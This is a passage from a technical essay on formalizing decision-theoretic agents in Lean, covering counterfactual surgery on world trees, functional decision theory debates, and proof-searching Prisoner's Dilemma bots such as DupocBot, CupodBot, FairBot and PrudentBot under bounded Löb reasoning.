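The evaluator `value` computes the actual payoff, using the native agent's choice at each agent leaf. `plug r w` performs the surgery by copying the tree `w` with `r` in place of every agent leaf. Two example worlds are `world1`, where the agent gets the amount it takes, and `world2`, where it gets five dollars whatever it does.

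```lean
def world1 : World := .agent
def world2 : World := .const 5

example : value world1 = value world2 := rfl
example : value (plug (.const 10) world1) = 10 := rfl
example : value (plug (.const 10) world2) = 5  := rfl
```

Both worlds pay 5. If the agent had taken the ten, `world1` would have paid 10, and `world2` would still have paid 5. The evaluated payoff doesn't contain this information, as a short proof shows:

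```lean
theorem no_payoff_surgery :
    ¬ ∃ s : Nat → Nat, ∀ w : World,
      s (value w) = value (plug (.const 10) w) := by
  intro ⟨s, h⟩
  have h1 : s 5 = 10 := h world1
  have h2 : s 5 = 5  := h world2
  omega
```

Suppose a function `s` could take the actual payoff of any world and return the payoff after surgery. It would have to send 5 to 10 because of `world1` and 5 to 5 because of `world2`, which no function can do. Like the inspector lemma, the theorem covers even functions that no computer could run. It also explains why the closed definition `world` could not be used for surgery, because Lean treats `world` as the number 5, with no record of where the 5 came from.

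Surgery needs more than the payoff, but it doesn't need the whole text. Instead of changing the tree, one can change what the evaluator does at an agent leaf:

```lean
def valueAs (k : Nat) : World → Nat
  | .agent        => k
  | .const n      => n
  | .ifFive c t e => if valueAs k c = 5 then valueAs k t else valueAs k e

theorem plug_eq_valueAs (k : Nat) (w : World) :
    value (plug (.const k) w) = valueAs k w := by
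  induction w with
  | agent => rfl
  | const n => rfl
  | ifFive c t e hc ht he => simp [plug, value, valueAs, hc, ht, he]
```

For a fixed tree `w`, the function that sends `k` to `valueAs k w` is a native world with a slot, like `worldOf`. By the theorem, substitution therefore gives the same answers as a shallow model whose slots are exactly the agent leaves. With the deep embedding, Lean can also derive the slots from the tree, and we can prove results about all worlds in the language at once. Besides this theorem, another such result, with almost the same proof, is that substituting 5, which the agent actually takes, never changes the payoff of any world.

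### Which occurrences count as the agent

One objection to the deep version is that facts about what would have happened should not depend on notation. `world1` and `world2` have the same payoff, but their counterfactuals differ because one uses `.agent` and the other uses `.const 5`.

The theorem `plug_eq_valueAs` partly resolves this. The result of surgery depends only on how the payoff varies with the agent leaf, so most rewriting makes no difference. For example, writing `world1` as `.ifFive .agent (.const 5) (.const 10)` gives the same payoffs for both bills. Also, `world1` and `world2` describe different situations, since the agent's choice matters in only one of them, and it would be worse if surgery could not distinguish them.

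The objection has more force when two trees seem to describe the same situation. The forecaster's bonus can be written as a tree with a gap `p` for the forecaster's program:

```lean
def offer (p : World) : World :=
  .ifFive p
    (.ifFive .agent (.const 105) (.const 110))
    (.ifFive .agent (.const 5) (.const 10))

def otherProgram : World := .ifFive (.const 5) (.const 5) (.const 10)

example : value (offer .agent)       = 105 := rfl
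example : value (offer otherProgram) = 105 := rfl
example : value (plug (.const 10) (offer .agent))       = 10  := rfl
example : value (plug (.const 10) (offer otherProgram)) = 110 := rfl
```

If the modeller represents the forecaster by an agent leaf, taking the ten would have cost the agent 95 dollars. If the forecaster instead has its own program without an agent leaf, taking the ten would have gained the agent 5 dollars. A deep embedding therefore repeats the error of `oneSlot` whenever the modeller overlooks a copy of the agent. Its advantage is that the omission is visible in the tree, where a theorem can refer to it.

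Even when every leaf is in place, decision theorists disagree about which ones to replace. `offer .agent` contains leaves for the forecast and leaves for the act. Causal decision theorists would replace only the leaves for the act, since the act doesn't cause the forecast, and would get 110. Under functional decision theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision function would lead to the best results. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) says that one function can have several implementations, and that all of them change together in the counterfactual. On this view, one replaces every leaf and gets 10.

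That rule assumes that one can recognise an implementation. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no real fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He also objects that, under functional decision theory, arbitrarily small changes to the world can alter what is rational. The `offer` example shows how this can happen, since replacing one leaf with an equivalent program reverses the advice. Soares and Fallenstein, who defend the approach, had already asked whether a theory could recognise the agent's algorithm in an opponent written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obfuscated. Finding all exact copies would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and other programs may be correlated with the agent without referring to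 it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the critics, concedes that the theory may have problems with its definitions but holds that one can construct well-defined variants that achieve its aims.

A matching rule that works is hard to find. If surgery matches only an agent leaf or an exact copy of the agent's text, it misses `otherProgram`. If it matches every subtree with the same value as the agent, it catches `otherProgram` but also changes subtrees that have that value by coincidence. For example, it would change the fixed payment in `world2` to ten dollars, although that payment has nothing to do with the agent.

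Nesov's post suggests a criterion between the two. Nesov wants the agent to work out what depends on it, rather than have the problem statement specify this. The post proposes inserting the agent's program into the world, discarding the record of where it was inserted, and letting the agent search for proofs about the result. Before it decides, the agent may well be able to prove that `agent()` and `agent2()` return the same value, but it normally cannot prove that `agent()` returns 5. A copy would then be a program whose agreement with the agent is provable before the decision, which excludes a payment that merely happens to be five dollars. Lean cannot draw this distinction for the native definitions above, because it proves both `forecast = agent` and `agent = .five` by computing them. The criterion requires a limited reasoner whose statements and proofs are data.

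Soares and Fallenstein present a procedure of this kind, proof-based updateless decision theory. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries each available policy for each outcome, and returns the first policy for which Peano arithmetic proves that the agent choosing it implies the outcome. The search doesn't need to locate the agent, since any proof that uses a hidden copy will already have identified that copy. Slepnev made the same point in the comments under the 2010 post, when asked what proof search adds to replacing every call to the agent with a constant. He said it adds little except that it detects a second program that provably returns the same value.

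But the procedure fails even for an agent as simple as the one that always takes the five. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" in a world where High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med. It therefore also proves, as in `vacuous`, that returning Med implies a payoff of 3, so the procedure may recommend Med. The problem disappears if the procedure evaluates its own choice, by an argument like Slepnev's, because it would adopt any policy it refuted. Proof search therefore suits an agent making its own decision better than an observer judging a constant program. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent at all, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalize counterfactuals. Substitution works for the rock, provided that someone has decided which leaf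 represents it.

Positive results exist for problems whose outcomes provably depend only on the chosen action, which makes them fair in roughly the sense of Yudkowsky and Soares. Barasz and colleagues had already proposed provability logic, a logic of what a proof system can prove about its own proofs, as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that, among agents written in such a logic, a proof-searching agent does at least as well as a given rival on any such problem if the agent's proof system can prove what the rival does and receives on that problem. This condition is demanding because the proof system must already be able to prove how well a good choice turns out.

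Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". On the first, the phrase means the particular function that the agent actually uses. It is mathematically impossible for that function to have had another output, just as it is for the native `agent` to equal `.ten`. On the second, the phrase means whatever algorithm the agent uses in the situation under discussion, so a different output is an ordinary possibility. The leaf `.agent` behaves in this second way, because `valueAs` can give it another value without contradiction. Kocurek argues that the second reading is enough for functional decision theory to give the advice its advocates want. The first reading matters mainly for an agent that is certain which algorithm it uses, as an artificial agent with access to its source code might be.

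For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean, much as `valueAs` reinterprets a leaf. This also answers Wolfgang Schwarz's worry that probabilities conditional on an impossibility might break the laws of probability, because the agent's "not" and "and" may change their meaning under the supposition while the theorist who states those laws keeps the classical meanings. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, since there are vastly many possible reinterpretations and agents seriously consider only a few. The modeller faces the same problem, because `valueAs` can reinterpret only the leaves that someone has marked.

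An operation that changes every occurrence avoids the question of which ones count. Duclaux and colleagues define the transpose of a program as the program with C and D exchanged everywhere in its source code, including inside the statements it tries to prove. Their proof system treats the two symbols alike, so the exchange turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Transposing both players therefore reverses both of their actions. The transpose of DupocBot is CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. In a match between the two, transposing both players only swaps their positions, so they must play opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be the one cooperating, because it would need a proof that CupodBot cooperates too, and the proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates at every search budget, which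 answers, for this proof system, a question that Critch and colleagues left open.

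## Purpose-built agent languages and arithmetic codes

DupocBot could be written in Mathlib's language of codes, but it is much easier to define a small language in which a proof search is a single operation. The Mathlib program would have to contain a proof checker, a loop over all proofs of at most *k* symbols and, through the recursion theorem, its own number, all built from eight operations on natural numbers. Its author would then have to prove that this huge tree searches for proofs before proving anything about cooperation. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post about agents that prove things about each other, proposes a small language of this kind for tournaments. It looks like Lisp and has operations for running an expression, quoting it and passing it to a theorem prover. Each agent also receives its own code, so nobody has to write a quine.

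A small language also allows theorems that fail in a larger one. In Mathlib's codes, C and D can only be numbers, say 1 and 0, which can also appear as loop counters or as parts of an opponent's code. The tree doesn't show which numbers are actions, so there is no sensible way to transpose a program, that is, to exchange C and D throughout it. If each action has its own symbol, the exchange is easy.

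Results about agents written in a purpose-built language are less general. Critch and colleagues criticize Tennenholtz's work on these games for inventing a programming language, and they state their own theorems for arbitrary Turing machines. But their agents call a function `proof_checker` that the paper never writes out, and they only list the properties that the proof system behind it should have. A Lean formalization needs an actual proof system, so Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific language and proof system. A smaller Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs and the 45 pairings among them.

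### Programs and hypotheses

In Duclaux and colleagues' formalization, a program is a tree of type `Prog`, and the statements it can try to prove are trees of type `Formula`. `Prog` has ten constructors. Seven make up the basic language, and three extend it to programs that have only partial information about their opponents. Here is a reduced version of the two types, with a simple form of simulation:

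```lean
mutual
  inductive Prog where
    | const  : Action → Prog            -- play this action
    | self   : Prog                     -- the player itself
    | opp    : Prog                     -- its opponent
    | sim    : Prog → Prog → Prog       -- do what p does against q
    | search : Nat → Formula → Prog → Prog → Prog
  inductive Formula where
    | plays : Prog → Prog → Action → Formula   -- p plays a against q
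    | eq    : Prog → Prog → Formula            -- p and q are the same tree
    | imp   : Formula → Formula → Formula
    | neg   : Formula → Formula
    | box   : Nat → Formula → Formula          -- provable in k symbols
end

def dupocBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)
def cupodBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .D) (.const .D) (.const .C)
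```

The keyword `mutual` lets the two types refer to each other, which they need to do because a program contains hypotheses and a hypothesis mentions programs. `search` takes a budget, a hypothesis, a program to run if the search succeeds, and another to run if it fails. DupocBot's hypothesis is that its opponent cooperates with it, and CupodBot's is that its opponent defects.

These types satisfy Lean's positivity rule because no constructor contains a function. The leaf `self` also makes the recursion theorem unnecessary. In Mathlib, CliqueBot's code contained its own description as an astronomically long chain of `succ` nodes. Here, the single leaf `self` replaces that chain, and the evaluator determines which agent it refers to. A version of CliqueBot takes one line, with `.eq .opp .self` as the hypothesis.

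The language has no loops or arithmetic, so a program cannot, for example, count the nodes in its opponent's tree and cooperate if the count is even. A theorem about every `Prog` therefore does not apply to most algorithms that read source code.

### Fuel without computation

The evaluator is a relation, `EvalGraph n me opp p a`, which means that the program `p` plays `a` with fuel `n` in the match of `me` against `opp`. At the start `p` is `me`, and later it is whichever part of the program the evaluator has reached. The relation takes `me` and `opp` as arguments because the leaves `self` and `opp` have no meaning outside a match.

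The evaluator needs fuel because programs can simulate each other endlessly. Suppose two players both have the program `.sim .opp .self`, which copies the opponent's action. To find the first player's action, the evaluator must run the second against the first, which means running the first against the second, and so on, so no amount of fuel produces an action. By definition, a program plays an action if some amount of fuel yields it. Duclaux and colleagues proved that more fuel never changes an answer and that no program plays two different actions in the same match.

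Lean can run Mathlib's `evaln`, but `EvalGraph` only defines what counts as a correct result. Its rule for `search` depends on whether a proof of at most *k* symbols exists. A computer could in principle check all of the finitely many candidates, but this would take far too long for any interesting *k*. The outcomes of matches are therefore theorems, proved by reasoning about the programs. Each theorem also specifies whether it holds for every budget *k* or only for all sufficiently large ones.

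### The proof system S and the second encoding

Duclaux and colleagues call the system in which the programs search for proofs S. It consists of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and two extra constants, *c*_C and *c*_D, for the two actions. One more axiom, which S includes in two forms, governs the constants:

(*c*_C = 0 and *c*_D = 1) or (*c*_C = 1 and *c*_D = 0)

The second form is the same statement with *c*_C and *c*_D exchanged. The axiom does not specify which action is 0. The standard reading makes C 0 and D 1, and the swapped reading reverses them. S can prove a sentence if and only if the sentence holds in every model of Peano arithmetic under both readings.

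S has no trees. Its sentences can mention only numbers, so the statement "CooperateBot plays C against DupocBot" has to refer to both programs by number. Although the programs are already syntax in Lean, they need a second encoding, this time inside the syntax of S. A program whose root is `search` has the code

⌜search *k* φ *p* *q*⌝ = ⟨6, ⟨*k*, ⟨⌜φ⌝, ⟨⌜*p*⌝, ⌜*q*⌝⟩⟩⟩⟩ + 1, where ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ = (*x* + *y*)² + *y*.

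The corner brackets stand for "the code of". For example, ⟨2, 3⟩ is 28. Different pairs get different numbers, but some numbers, such as 3, are not the code of any pair, so unlike in Mathlib, not every number is a program. This pairing can be written directly in S with plus and times. Mathlib's pairing cannot, because it uses one formula if *a* < *b* and another otherwise, and no single expression built from plus and times matches both.

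When DupocBot starts its search, its hypothesis `.plays .opp .self .C` has to become a sentence of S. The sentence uses an arithmetical formula Run(*x*, *y*, *z*), which expresses that program number *x*, with program number *y* as its opponent, halts with output *z*. The translation replaces *x* and *y* with expressions for the codes of the two players, and *z* with *c*_C. Duclaux and colleagues defined `EvalGraph` itself as a relation in arithmetic, so proofs in S are about the same evaluator that appears in the Lean theorems.

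### Bounded provability

The length of a proof in S is the total number of symbols in all its steps. The formula □ₖφ, read "box *k* φ", means that some number encodes a proof of φ of length at most *k*. Since only finitely many proofs are that short, it is enough for the formula to quantify over numbers up to a certain bound.

□ₖφ is a sentence of S, so programs can search for proofs of it and proofs in S can use it. A researcher can also state in Lean, outside S, that φ has a short proof in S. The two statements have the same truth value, but □ₖφ or its negation may be hard to prove in S.

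The proof system also needs a compact notation for numbers. A proof contains the sentence it proves, so it is at least as long as that sentence. DupocBot's hypothesis mentions DupocBot, whose source code contains the number *k*. Textbooks on Peano arithmetic usually write 5 as SSSSS0, where S stands for "successor". In that notation, the hypothesis alone would have more than *k* symbols, so the search would fail against every opponent. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* therefore assumes a proof system that writes numbers in binary, and Duclaux and colleagues built their proof system S that way. In binary, a budget *k* of one billion takes about thirty digits.

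### DupocBot's matches

DupocBot defects at every budget against DefectBot, which always defects. S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so it has no proof of any length that DefectBot cooperates, and the search fails. Soundness also ensures that no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates too.

Against CooperateBot, DupocBot's hypothesis is true, so DupocBot cooperates if a proof fits its budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that the statement "for every *k*, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(*k*)" holds in every model under both readings. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S can therefore prove it, with a proof of some fixed length *N*. Applying the statement to a particular *k* adds only about as many symbols as *k* has digits, so DupocBot cooperates once *k* is somewhat larger than *N*. They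 don't write the proof out, and their argument doesn't show how large *N* is. Critch and colleagues give example budgets for CupodBot, which similarly needs a short enough proof that DefectBot defects. With a budget of ten characters, it finds no proof and cooperates with DefectBot. They expect a billion characters, which they put at about 200,000 pages, to be plenty.

For large *k*, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science students and faculty members what the two copies would do, and around 95% answered that neither would find a proof and both would defect.

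The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy. If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, both searches find it and *p*(*k*) is true. A single proof in S, based on DupocBot's source code, establishes this implication for all *k*. The bounded theorem then implies that, for all *k* above some threshold, *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols.

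To see why, we use Gödel's methods of self-reference to construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a short proof, then *p*(*k*)". Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. S can check that proof and so prove that Ψ has a short proof. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of *p*(*k*). If that proof fits the budget, both copies find it and cooperate, so *p*(*k*) is true. Thus, if Ψ has a short proof, *p*(*k*) is true. This is the statement Ψ, so we have proved Ψ, and S can carry out the same argument in few enough symbols for the proof to count as short. Hence *p*(*k*) is true and S can prove it within the budget, without either copy having to move first.

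In the delicate step, S must prove that a sentence has a proof of length ℓ. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this proof in S grows in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for S, a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. This is enough because the proofs that S has to check have lengths bounded by a power of log *k*, which is much smaller than *k* when *k* is large. Still, a "sufficiently large" *k* may be very large. If the proofs had exactly log₂ *k* symbols, the sixteenth power of their length would stay below *k* only from about *k* = 2¹⁰⁸ onwards. The polynomial is only an upper bound, so a smaller *k* may well suffice.

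Cooperation also does not depend on how the agents search for a proof. Going through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but Critch and colleagues point out that two agents that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

Löb's theorem also makes some agents behave differently from how their designers intended. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large *k*, it defects against every program, although Critch and colleagues had written that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which never defects. If DIMCID proves the implication, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the implication vacuously true. Because a proof of the implication would make it true, Löb's theorem shows that it has a proof, whoever the opponent is. Like the agent in the five-and-ten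 problem, DIMCID mistakenly treats an ordinary implication as a statement about what would happen.

### Exchanging C and D

For the reduced language, transposition, the operation that settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, is a pair of short functions, with `swap` exchanging the two actions as before:

```lean
mutual
  def Prog.transpose : Prog → Prog
    | .const a        => .const (swap a)
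    | .self           => .self
    | .opp            => .opp
    | .sim p q        => .sim p.transpose q.transpose
    | .search k φ p q => .search k φ.transpose p.transpose q.transpose
  def Formula.transpose : Formula → Formula
    | .plays p q a => .plays p.transpose q.transpose (swap a)
    | .eq p q      => .eq p.transpose q.transpose
    | .imp φ ψ     => .imp φ.transpose ψ.transpose
    | .neg φ       => .neg φ.transpose
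    | .box k φ     => .box k φ.transpose
end

example (k : Nat) : (dupocBot k).transpose = cupodBot k := by
  simp [dupocBot, cupodBot, Prog.transpose, Formula.transpose, swap]
```

The exchange must apply to the hypothesis as well as the output. Reversing only DupocBot's output would give a program that defects when it finds a proof of cooperation and cooperates otherwise. That program exploits CooperateBot, whereas CupodBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

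Transposition can also, in a sense, be defined on behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues proved that transposing both players reverses both actions, so a transposed program's answer to an opponent *x* is the opposite of the original program's answer to the transpose of *x*. This describes the new behaviour entirely in terms of the old, but transposing *x* still requires exchanging C and D in its text, so at least the opponents must be represented as syntax.

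Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument for this match and explained why it was insufficient. Exchanging C and D in the source code of DupocBot gives CupodBot, but both programs call the same proof checker, which the exchange leaves unchanged, so statements about one action might be easier to prove than statements about the other. This cannot happen in S, because exchanging *c*_C and *c*_D on every line of a proof gives a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same number of symbols. The logical steps remain valid because the rules of logic do not depend on which constant occurs. The axioms of Peano arithmetic contain neither constant, and the action axiom becomes its second form, which is also an axiom. If S had instead declared that C is 0 and D is 1, the exchange would have turned that axiom into a falsehood.

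Referring to programs by ordinary numerals would cause a subtler problem. Let *n* be the code of CooperateBot. The numeral for *n* contains neither *c*_C nor *c*_D, so exchanging the constants in "program *n* plays *c*_C" would give "program *n* plays *c*_D", which still refers to CooperateBot and is false. Exchanging the constants preserves provability, so S could not prove the first sentence either. The swapped reading leads to the same conclusion. CooperateBot's source code contains the action value 0, which means D under that reading, so the first sentence would be false there. S therefore could not even prove that CooperateBot cooperates, and DupocBot would defect against it at every budget.

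The names of programs therefore have to change along with the actions. Duclaux and colleagues define a function reval(*u*, *w*, *x*), which takes the program with code *x* and replaces every action value 0 in it by *u* and every 1 by *w*. The names of the two constant programs then look like this:

| Program | Name in S | Value, standard reading | Value, swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | reval(*c*_C, *c*_D, *n*) | code of CooperateBot | code of DefectBot |
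| DefectBot | reval(*c*_D, *c*_C, *n*) | code of DefectBot | code of CooperateBot |

Swapping the constants in one name gives exactly the other name. The sentence "CooperateBot plays C" is now true under both readings, because the swapped reading changes both the program and the action. Every other program shares a numeral with its transpose in the same way, and *x* is the smaller of their two codes. If a program contains no actions, it is its own transpose, and its name uses 0 and 1 in place of the constants.

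With these names, exchanging the constants in "π plays *a* against π′" gives exactly the sentence "the transpose of π plays the opposite of *a* against the transpose of π′". The rest of the proof is by induction on the programs' execution. A constant program and its transpose play opposite actions. If a program searches for a proof of a hypothesis, its transpose searches for a proof of the exchanged hypothesis with the same budget, and either both searches succeed or both fail. The two programs therefore take corresponding paths at every branch and end with opposite actions.

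This theorem was the missing step in the proof that DupocBot and CupodBot end with (D, C). It also implies that two copies of CupodBot defect for large *k*, because two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program. A program that is its own transpose can never settle on an action against a copy of itself, since transposing them would leave both players unchanged but reverse their actions. One example is the program that copies its opponent, which loops against itself.

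The outcome (D, C) holds at every budget because the argument never needs a proof to fit into *k* symbols. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, yet neither bot finds a proof. Each would have to prove that the other's search fails, and neither can do so within the budget, however large *k* is.

### Proving that a search fails

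When a program's search with budget *k* fails, S cannot always prove in at most *k* symbols what the program does as a result. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The defection follows directly from the failed search, but S has no proof of it in at most *k* symbols.

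In some matches, everything depends on how long a proof of a failed search must be. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot with the same budget, and cooperates with everyone else:

```lean
def cupodTrollBot (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.eq .opp (cupodBot k)) (.const .D) (.const .C)
```

Against DupocBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would have to prove within *k* symbols that this *k*-symbol search fails, and nobody knows whether it can. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would also allow S to prove, in about *n* symbols, that no proof of at most *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound of *n*^ε symbols is too weak to rule this out. The Lean theorem about the match therefore has two cases, (C, C) if DupocBot's proof fits within *k* symbols and (D, C) if it does not.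 Nine of the 78 pairings among the project's twelve main programs have this form.

### Agents as modal formulas

Barasz and colleagues avoided such questions by leaving out proof lengths. They call proofs about algorithms that refer to each other "difficult and untidy" because such proofs rely on delicate bounds on proof length. Their agents are formulas of Peano arithmetic with one free variable. To play agent *X* against agent *Y*, one substitutes the Gödel code of *Y* for the variable in *X*. *X* cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false.

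They concentrate on modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against the agent itself and against simpler agents. With □ for "provable in Peano arithmetic", FairBot, the unbounded counterpart of DupocBot, satisfies

FairBot cooperates with *X* ↔ □(*X* cooperates with FairBot).

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. Then □*A* implies *B*, and □*B* implies *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) implies *A* and *B*. Löb's theorem then gives *A* and *B*. The FairBots don't need to be copies, and the argument still works if they use different programming languages, different Gödel numberings or even, within limits, different proof systems.

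One can also work out the results of such matches without looking for proofs, and two of the researchers wrote a computer program that does so. The method comes from the semantics of provability logic. Imagine a sequence of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count a statement as provable at a stage if it holds at all earlier stages. At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so everything counts as provable. The actions eventually stop changing, and the final ones are what the agents really do:

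| Agent and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against unbounded CupodBot | C | D | D | D |
| Unbounded CupodBot against FairBot | D | C | C | C |

A short calculation shows that the last two rows give the same result as transposition. The match between DupocBot and CupodBot is easy to work out if proof lengths are ignored, but it had been an open question whether the result carries over to programs with a finite budget.

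Modal agents respond to more than their opponents' behaviour but to less than the full source code. No modal agent can do what CliqueBot does, because a modal agent must treat two programs alike if they provably give the same answers. But a modal agent can distinguish two agents whose conditions for cooperating hold in the same cases. The comments on *Is there only one FairBot?* describe a variant that cooperates if it is provable that its opponent's cooperation is provable. Peano arithmetic proves only truths about provability, so the extra "provable" doesn't change whether the condition holds. It does affect how PrudentBot, an agent that Barasz and colleagues designed to defect against CooperateBot, responds to the variant.

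PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which amounts to ignoring stage 0 in the table. FairBot defects against DefectBot from stage 1 onwards, so it meets the second condition. The variant does not, because it still cooperates with DefectBot at stage 1 and defects only from stage 2 onwards. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against the variant.

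The extra assumption is needed to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This requires showing that a search for a proof fails, which Peano arithmetic cannot do without assuming its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would also hold for agents with bounded searches. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot whose two searches have the same budget *k*. For large *k* it defects against CooperateBot, as intended. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot again depends on how long a proof of a failed search must be. A larger budget for the second search may help, and "the right parameters" would perhaps have to include one.

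According to Duclaux and colleagues, the closest earlier work in Lean is the library ModalAgents (Berns, 2026), which formalizes the agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability. It has no proof lengths, and it has no evaluator because it hardly needs one: a modal agent is a formula, and its action is the formula's truth value. This makes ModalAgents a different kind of deep embedding from `Prog`. It can represent FairBot and PrudentBot, but its agents have no search budget, so it cannot represent the worrier, which cooperates only after a long search fails to find a proof that 0 = 1.

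## What deep embeddings cost in proof effort

Lean's theorems and tactics work directly on a native agent. If the agent is a code, its author first has to prove facts too obvious to state about a native function, such as that its addition procedure returns the sum. Most of these proofs are short. But when agents also search for proofs about each other, the work can grow from a few thousand lines to more than a hundred thousand.

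### Arithmetic and lists as codes

A native function adds two numbers with `a + b`. In the Isabelle theory *Partial recursive functions*, which uses a language of codes similar to Mathlib's, addition is the code `Pr 1 (Id 1 0) (Cn 3 S [Id 3 1])`, a loop that starts from *b* and adds 1 to it *a* times. The theory proves two lemmas about this code. The first is that the code is well formed, meaning that every part receives the right number of arguments. The second is that running the code on *a* and *b* gives *a* + *b*, which takes an induction on *a*. Subtraction needs more because the language can add 1 but not subtract it. The theory first builds a loop that computes *n* − 1, then a second loop that repeats the first, and finally swaps the arguments. Each piece has its own lemmas.

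Mathlib's codes don't need the lemmas about numbers of arguments, because every program takes a single number. But data has to be packed into numbers and unpacked again, and unpacking a pair involves a square root. So to show that the codes compute the same primitive recursive functions as the textbook definition, Carneiro had to prove that the textbook operations can compute square roots.

An agent that remembers earlier rounds of a game needs lists. Mathlib encodes the empty list as 0, and any other list as one more than the pair of its first element and the code of the rest. If 1 stands for cooperation, the history of an opponent who has cooperated five times is the number 228,947,163. Carneiro also had to prove that programs can process such lists. Mathlib can state that a program can go through a list element by element only after the list encoding has been proved computable, and that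 proof itself involves going through a list element by element. Carneiro avoided this circularity by first treating lists of numbers, for which computability is trivial because every number encodes exactly one such list.

Mathlib users rarely write out a code by hand. They usually define a native function, prove that it is computable and let a theorem such as `fixed_point₂` supply the code, as with CliqueBot. This saves them from building loops, but they need a computability proof for every function the agent uses. For example, an agent might cooperate with opponents whose source code has an even number of nodes. Counting the nodes takes a few lines of Lean, but the user must also prove that this recursion over trees and the test for evenness are computable. They don't need this proof if they count nodes only in their own reasoning about agents, such as in a theorem about all small programs.

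### Keeping track of fuel

Suppose a native function `f` sends `x` to `y`, and `g` sends `y` to `z`. Lean proves in one line that applying both gives `z`. The second example below is the counterpart for codes:

```lean
example (f g : ℕ → ℕ) (x y z : ℕ) (hf : f x = y) (hg : g y = z) :
    g (f x) = z := by rw [hf, hg]

example (c d : Code) (j k x y z : ℕ)
    (hc : y ∈ Code.evaln j c x) (hd : z ∈ Code.evaln k d y) :
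    ∃ m, z ∈ Code.evaln m (.comp d c) x := by
  refine Code.evaln_complete.1 ?_
  have h : z ∈ (c.eval x).bind d.eval :=
    Part.mem_bind (Code.evaln_sound hc) (Code.evaln_sound hd)
  exact h
```

If the first program has fuel `j` and the second has fuel `k`, the theorem guarantees that some amount `m` is enough for the combined program. The proof switches to the evaluator without fuel, combines the two results there and switches back, so it doesn't give a value for `m`. The larger of `j` and `k` would be enough, but proving this requires unfolding the definition of `evaln` and showing that extra fuel doesn't change either result. An author who wants to know whether an agent answers within a given limit has to repeat this work at every step of the program.

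### Rewriting and tactics

Lean can prove that the native functions `sumFn` and `prodFn` are equal, so it can replace one with the other in any statement. The codes `sumCode` and `prodCode` are different trees with the same outputs, so the replacement is safe only where the evaluator is applied to them. The Isabelle theory defines a separate relation for "same outputs" and proves that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, properties that equality already has in Isabelle. To replace part of a larger program, one also needs a lemma that the larger program's outputs stay the same. That lemma may be false if the larger program reads source code.

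Proofs inside an embedded logic take even more effort. Lean proves 0 + *n* = *n* with a single tactic call. A bot can find a proof of the same fact in S, the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built, only if there is a derivation from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, including an instance of the induction axiom. Lean's arithmetic tactics don't produce such derivations. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, Paulson (2021) proved basic facts about finite sets in Isabelle, then had to repeat some of the proofs inside an embedded set theory "with infinitely greater effort".

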